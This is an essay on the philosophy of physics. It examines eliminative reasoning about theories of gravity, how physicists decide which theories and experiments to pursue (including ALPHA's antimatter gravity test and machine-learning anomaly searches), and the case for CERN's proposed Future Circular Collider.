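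In *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning*, a talk given in May 2026, Smeenk argues that physicists eliminate theories mainly by combining such tests. A theory of gravity connects its predictions for planets, collapsed stars and the whole universe, so a theorist can't adjust one without affecting the others. But Smeenk sees two limits. Physicists rely on the theory itself to determine where one regime ends and another begins, and the method is fragile where the theory provides few connections between regimes.

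Cosmology is a weak point for this reason. The 2022 survey *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* describes a framework, modelled on the PPN framework, for the expansion of the universe and the growth of structure in it. At the time, observations had constrained its parameters only weakly. The survey adds that even a successful elimination might not force a choice among explanations of why the expansion is accelerating.

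James Woodward's 2024 account of elimination lowers the standard a list has to meet. According to Smeenk's summary, Woodward counts a theory as close to the truth if it correctly describes how quantities depend on one another. The list would then need to cover the possible patterns of dependence, which may be manageable even when nobody can list all the possible theories. Newton's theory shows why this is attractive. Newton had not conceived of general relativity, but he was right, to a very good approximation, about how the force between slow, distant bodies depends on their separation, and physicists kept that result when they replaced his theory. Smeenk objects that Woodward neglects the connections between regimes.

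Lydia Patton discusses a different worry in *Expanding theory testing in general relativity* (2020), that the method of observation may itself assume the theory under test. LIGO's physicists calculate the waves that colliding objects should produce and search the noisy data for a match. These calculations may assume general relativity. If a real wave differed slightly from Einstein's prediction, it might still match a wave calculated for objects with somewhat different masses. The physicists would then report the wrong masses and miss the failure of the theory.

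In 2009, Nicolás Yunes and Frans Pretorius proposed a remedy, the parametrised post-Einsteinian framework. It adds adjustable numbers to the strength and timing of the calculated waves, and particular values of these numbers give back general relativity. Physicists can then measure the numbers without first choosing a rival theory. Patton concludes more generally that making a theory more abstract can make it easier to test. But the framework still can't reveal a wave so unusual that the search never picks it out of the noise.

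### Can there be evidence for the list itself?

McCoy thinks none of this solves the original problem. A classification like the PPN framework replaces a list of theories with a list of types of theory, and people still need a reason to think the true theory belongs to one of those types. Patrick Forber treats elimination more modestly, as a way of framing a problem. Setting out the possibilities shows scientists which differences matter and what to measure next, even if the list is incomplete. McCoy accepts that this is useful, but argues that it gives scientists a reason to pursue the surviving theory, not to believe it.

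McCoy draws on the philosopher Richard Dawid, who argues that if many capable people search for alternatives to a theory and find none, their failure is evidence that few alternatives exist. McCoy compares this to an Easter egg hunt. If children search a garden thoroughly and find no more eggs, there are probably few left. The evidence is about the search, so it can support the list of candidates without coming from any theory on it.

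An unsuccessful search for rival theories supports the list more strongly if the search was likely to find any that exist. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a theory has no serious rivals. If a search would miss existing rivals 70% of the time, finding none raises the probability only to 26%. If it would miss them 10% of the time, the probability rises to 71%. Even if the theory has no serious rivals, it might be false, because there might be no correct theory of the kind people were looking for.

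General relativity is a warning here, because a physicist in 1950 could have pointed out that no serious rival had appeared in 35 years, but hardly anyone had been looking for one. Massive gravity is a worse case, because people had looked and then stopped because of a mistaken theorem. McCoy acknowledges that such explanations for a lack of rivals can defeat the argument, but answers that critics have to show this case by case. That is fair, but a gardener knows roughly how many places there are to hide an egg, and theorists have no comparable knowledge of the theories they haven't considered.

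Dawid mainly applies his argument to string theory, which has many supporters although no experiment has tested its distinctive claims. He argues for it on the grounds that physicists have looked for alternatives and found none, that it explains things it was not designed to explain, and that similar research has succeeded before. Smeenk agrees that physicists have used arguments of this kind successfully, but only for theories they could apply to accessible phenomena. Those applications settled what a rival would have to explain. String theory has no such applications, so people can't agree on what counts as an alternative to it, and therefore can't agree on whether the search for one has failed.

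Smeenk relies more on independent measurements that agree. The physicist Jean Perrin used 13 methods to determine Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The results agreed, which would have been a remarkable coincidence if matter were not made of atoms and molecules. McCoy replies that this argument also assumes that no rival theory would have predicted the same agreement. That is correct, but it weakens Perrin's conclusion only slightly, because opponents of atoms had spent decades trying to explain the behaviour of matter without them and had produced no theory that predicted the agreement. Their failure is a better example of Dawid's argument than string theory is, because they knew exactly which measurements a rival had to explain.

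## Which experiments are worth doing when no theory is favoured?

McCoy's view that elimination can justify pursuing a theory without justifying belief in it relies on a distinction that the philosopher Larry Laudan drew in 1977. Scientists accept a theory when they treat it as if it were true, and pursue it when they work on it, for instance by developing its mathematics or designing a test. Laudan wanted to explain how new theories succeed. A new theory has nearly always passed fewer tests than the established one, so if scientists worked only on the best-supported theories, no new theory could gain as much support.

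Laudan concluded that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems, but that they can reasonably pursue the one that is solving new problems fastest. One of his examples, which Fischer recounts in *Scientific Promise* (2026), was John Dalton's atomic theory. Most chemists of Dalton's time explained reactions by supposing that each element combines more readily with certain others. That theory had a century of successes behind it, while Dalton's faced serious problems. But Dalton predicted that elements combine in fixed ratios, which gave chemists many weights to measure.

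Fischer finds this rule hard to apply. A new theory has no record of solving problems, so the rule can't explain why anyone starts work on it. The rule's answer also depends on the period considered. Particle physics seems slow since the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, but very successful if we include the twentieth century.

### The case for ugly models

In *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, the philosopher Martin King (2025) argues that particle physicists now have good reason to work on what he calls ugly models, which are ad hoc, narrow, complicated or implausible. His argument depends on the state of the field, in which the Large Hadron Collider has found no particles beyond the Standard Model and no collider with more energy will start for decades. Experiments have already excluded the most attractive versions of many theories, and physicists can't yet test models that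 only a future collider could reach.

When no theory is favoured, King thinks some physicists should work on a model if it might solve a real problem and either takes a radically new approach or can be tested at once. The relaxion, which theorists proposed in 2015, takes a new approach. It proposes that the Higgs boson is light because a field changed slowly in the early universe and came to rest when the Higgs mass was small. The simplest version requires the early universe to have expanded by a factor of e (about 2.7) some 10³³ times in succession, whereas most cosmological models need only 50 or 60. King treats this conflict as a problem to work on, and theorists have since proposed versions that need less expansion.

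Other models are worth testing because the tests are easy. A 2018 scan of one extended version of supersymmetry found that only 2,500 of 25 million points survived, but existing data could test those that remained. Physicists have also searched a discarded piece of the collider's beam pipe for magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, mainly because the pipe was available.

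### Does antimatter fall upwards?

Repulsive gravity is the clearest of King's four cases. Some theorists proposed that matter and antimatter repel each other gravitationally. This might explain why the universe's expansion is accelerating and why we see so little antimatter. The proposal conflicts with the usual understanding of general relativity, and few physicists expected it to be right.

The ALPHA experiment at CERN tested it with antihydrogen, whose atoms each contain an antiproton and a positron. These atoms have no net charge, so stray electric fields disturb them much less than they would disturb bare antiprotons. The test was simple in principle:

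1. The experimenters held antihydrogen atoms in a vertical magnetic trap.
2. They opened the trap at the top and bottom.
3. They counted the flashes of particles produced when escaping atoms met ordinary matter and annihilated.
4. They compared the counts at the two ends with simulations.

The atoms were already moving, so some would escape upwards even if gravity pulled them down. With ordinary gravity, about 80% should leave through the bottom. In 2023 ALPHA reported a probability of less than 10⁻¹⁵ that its data were consistent with a repulsion as strong as ordinary gravity.

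King concedes that physicists usually learn little from such a result, because it confirms what they already assumed. He thinks the experiment was still worth doing, since CERN was already producing antiprotons and the question had a clear answer. This seems to understate the experiment's value, because earlier experiments had not been precise enough to show which way antimatter falls. The result also counts against every model in which antimatter falls upwards that strongly, so its value doesn't depend on how good the original proposal was.

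### Can anyone calculate what an experiment is worth?

The philosopher Rune Nyrup treats the choice of what to pursue as a problem in decision theory, in which scientists try to get the most knowledge from limited resources. In Fischer's version for experiments, the expected gain is

Σ P(outcome) × gain(outcome)

and the experiment's worth is this sum minus its cost. The gain can include new data, methods and training as well as a verdict on a theory. Expected information, measured in bits, is a special case that ignores how much the question matters.

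Suppose physicists assign a value of one unit to confirming that antimatter falls down and a million units to discovering that it falls up. Someone who thinks the probability of it falling up is one in a billion should expect the experiment to yield about 1.001 units. If they think the probability is one in a million, they should expect about 2 units, and if they think it is one in a thousand, about 1,001.

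King objects that nobody can supply real numbers for such a calculation, and that most people want to know how scientists arrive at the numbers. He also complains that the formula has no separate place for novelty or ease of testing, but this is only partly fair to Fischer's version, in which an easy test has a lower cost. King's first objection, which Fischer largely accepts, is harder to answer because people would have to measure knowledge and money in the same units and list every possible outcome in advance.

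Physicists can still use the formula to settle some disagreements. If two experiments have the same expected gain, they should choose the cheaper one. In the antimatter example, if one sceptic puts the probability of repulsive gravity at one in a million and another at one in a billion, their probabilities differ by a factor of a thousand, but their estimates of the experiment's value differ only by a factor of two. They can therefore still agree that the experiment is worth a modest sum.

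### What makes an experiment promising

Fischer argues that philosophers have concentrated too much on which theories are worth pursuing. An experiment can be worth more than any theory it tests, because one instrument may serve many purposes, and physicists can often test the same theory in several ways. He therefore looks for good qualities in the experiments themselves.

An experiment is likely to teach more if its signal stands out clearly from the background, its results are precise, and experimenters can interpret them without relying on doubtful theories. It also helps if the experiment can detect a wide range of signals, especially when nobody knows what to expect. Radio astronomers discovered pulsars in 1967 without looking for them, because their equipment could record unusually rapid changes.

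Simpler experiments cost less. Physicists can test an extremely precise prediction of the Standard Model by measuring the magnetism of a single electron with a device called a Penning trap. The measurement needs only a few people and equipment about the size of a small car. Building on existing equipment and skills also saves money.

Precision and breadth can conflict. Fermilab's measurement of the muon's magnetism was very precise, but the experiment was built to determine only that number. Experimenters may accept this narrowness when they have a definite hypothesis to test, but those who are exploring will usually give up some precision for breadth.

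Fischer recommends designing experiments so that physicists learn something from every foreseeable result. They could expect this of the Large Hadron Collider when they were looking for the Higgs boson. But physicists can't foresee every result, or how much they will value it. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson couldn't get rid of noise in their radio antenna and suspected that the pigeons living in it were causing it, but the noise turned out to be the cosmic microwave background.

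### Wells against "signalism"

Wells gives theories a larger role in choosing experiments. He counts exclusions from the theory canon as discoveries, so he argues that only experiments aimed at specific theories beyond the Standard Model can guarantee a discovery. He would judge a proposed experiment by whether it can exclude something that all earlier experiments together could not. The rival approach, which he calls signalism, is to look for departures from the Standard Model, or for complete surprises, while refusing to consider any speculative theory.

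Wells's main objection is that signalists can't justify their choices. Experimenters could look for an unlimited number of strange signals, so they have to choose, and any good reason for choosing implies some view about what lies beyond the Standard Model. A physicist who wants a more powerful collider because it might produce a new particle is already speculating. Without such reasons, Wells writes, it is hard to say why analysing collisions is better than throwing a vase off the Eiffel Tower to see what happens.

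The same difficulty arises with precise measurements. Physicists could study how W particles scatter at high energies, or measure the mass of a known particle, the Λ_b, more accurately. Neither would improve their knowledge of the Standard Model's adjustable parameters, but they prefer the first because speculative theories are more likely to predict a departure from the Standard Model there. Wells also uses experiments on antimatter and gravity to show the risk of not saying which theory an experiment tests, since people then can't judge what it would add to earlier observations.

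This is a strong argument for considering theories when choosing an experiment, but the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because we learn very little from excluding an improbable region. The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Martin Perl wrote that narrow experiments based on speculative theories "teach us little if the answer is no". Wells replies that an experiment can test a speculative theory and still be broad. That is true, but it suggests that part of the experiment's value comes from its breadth and would remain if the theory were worthless.

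### Surprises and exploration

Some important discoveries were made without a theory to guide them. Wells himself cites the muon, which Carl Anderson and Seth Neddermeyer found in cosmic rays. The discovery of CP violation in 1964 was also a surprise, as shown by theorists' many attempts to explain it away. An experimenter could look for the forbidden kaon decay simply to test an accepted symmetry, without a speculative theory of how it might fail.

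Wells answers that nobody can plan an unexpected discovery, and that most discoveries of the past century confirmed something theorists had already proposed. He adds that experiments designed to test theories are at least as likely as any others to find something unexpected. This is plausible for a detector that records many kinds of particle, but much less so for an instrument that measures a single number.

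Experimenters can also explore methodically without predicting what they will find. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted discovered that a wire carrying a current moves a nearby compass needle. André-Marie Ampère then varied the needle's position around the wire to find a general rule. Fischer points out that Ampère had no hypothesis to confirm or reject.

Quarks and gluons that fly out of a particle collision turn into narrow sprays of particles called jets. The theory of the strong force predicts jets, but nobody can calculate from it exactly how the particles in them are distributed. Experimenters have therefore measured jets in detail, and theorists have adjusted several quite different models to fit the results. The measurements were useful even though they didn't show which model was right.

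Exploratory experiments can also produce useful negative results. Physicists measure Higgs bosons produced in especially energetic collisions and compare them with the Standard Model, without a particular rival theory in mind. They can express any agreement as limits on a general list of possible departures from the Standard Model, which contains at least 2,499 adjustable numbers. Theorists can use these limits to see which departures are still possible, and experimenters can use them to decide where to look next.

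Wells could say this supports his view, because he includes the general list among the theories in the canon. But if such a list counts as a theory, then theory guides almost any orderly search. His argument is then an objection to searching at random, which few physicists do, and a much weaker objection to searching without a specific model.

### Letting an algorithm look for anomalies

Experimenters have recently begun to use machine learning to search for new particles without specifying what they should look like. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) reviews these methods. In one of them, an algorithm learns to distinguish two sets of collisions, the first of which would contain a larger share of any new particles. The first set might consist of collisions in which two jets have a combined mass near a chosen value, and the second of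 collisions just outside that range. If there is no new particle, the sets should differ only by chance, and the algorithm should be unable to tell them apart reliably.

Even these searches depend on assumptions. Statisticians have proved that no test can be sensitive to every possible departure from expectation, so experimenters must choose which collisions and properties to examine. In a search for unusual pairs of jets, CMS assumed that a new particle would have a definite mass and decay into two jets. CMS tried its methods on about 20 hypothetical signals. The methods made some signals up to six times as significant as an ordinary search would have, but were generally at least a factor of two worse than an algorithm trained to recognize the particular signal. For several signals, none of the methods helped.

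None of the searches in the review found a new particle, and such null results are hard to turn into exclusion limits. An algorithm trained on data with no signal will be bad at recognizing one, so applying it to a hypothetical particle would give a very poor limit. Experimenters instead have to add simulated signals to the data, retrain the algorithm and see whether it finds them. They must repeat this for different amounts of signal and for each kind of particle. According to Amram and colleagues, scanning a parameter space thoroughly this way takes too much computing, and outsiders usually can't use this method at all because they lack the full data.

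Some other methods avoid this problem by training the algorithm before applying it to the data under test. CMS has published one such algorithm so that theorists can apply it to their own models, and ATLAS has set up a system where they can submit signals. The resulting limits still cover only the models that somebody thinks to try.

If a general search finds an excess, a second search designed around it can't give a valid significance using the same data, because nobody would have run it without the excess. Amram and colleagues suggest holding back 20% to 50% of the data for the second search. Statistical significance grows roughly as the square root of the amount of data, so a targeted search that is twice as sensitive can reach the same significance with one-fifth of the data as the general search did with the other four-fifths.

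Wells is right that physicists can usually say more clearly what they have learned from a null result if they began with a theory. But general searches are still worth doing alongside targeted ones, even if many of their null results never lead to limits, because they can use existing data and find signals that targeted searches would miss.

### The next collider at CERN

A new collider needs a stronger justification because it costs much more. CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider would occupy a tunnel 91 km around. King reports that a first machine, colliding electrons and positrons, could start in the late 2040s. A proton collider with an energy of up to 100 TeV, about seven times that of the Large Hadron Collider, could follow in the mid-2070s. Fischer gives an estimated cost of at least $30 billion and a timeline of up to 70 years. CERN published a feasibility study in 2025, and in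 September 2026 Fischer described the collider as still under consideration.

The proposal easily meets Wells's standard, since the proton machine could exclude particles too heavy for any earlier collider to produce. But a machine with the same energy would meet the standard whatever its price, so meeting it can't show that the project is worth the money. Hossenfelder could accept that exclusions are guaranteed and still think they are a poor return on the spending.

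King's argument gives the collider little direct support. It justifies testing implausible models when the equipment already exists, but he sets aside whether physicists should build a new machine. He also notes that no widely accepted argument predicts new particles below 100 TeV.

The good qualities that Fischer describes help explain the collider's appeal. It would be sensitive to many kinds of new physics and would build on CERN's long experience with circular colliders, which the engineer Stephen Myers considers a major advantage. In 1989 CERN's circular collider, LEP, was competing with a new type of linear collider at Stanford. LEP soon produced many more collisions because its builders were using a familiar design. Myers also thinks the United States' Superconducting Super Collider, abandoned in 1993 as its projected cost soared, suffered from having a site with no existing accelerators.

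If no machine follows the Large Hadron Collider for a long time, young physicists may have nowhere to learn how to build and run one. That is a reason to build some large accelerator, but physicists who propose a particular one still have to show that it would answer questions important enough to justify the expense. A Penning trap is simpler, but it answers different questions from a collider, so choosing between them also requires comparing the value of the answers.

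The philosopher Jamie Shaw doubts that anyone can reliably make such comparisons for basic research without an outside deadline. He cites studies in which reviewers' scores predicted the success of papers and proposals to some degree over periods of less than five years, but not over longer ones. Fischer replies that basic research has deadlines of its own, because a community can lose its skills while it waits. That is a reason not to delay, but it doesn't make results from the 2070s any easier to predict. The electron–positron machine is safer in this respect, because physicists already know that the Higgs boson exists and could use the machine to measure it more precisely, whether or not any new particle appears.
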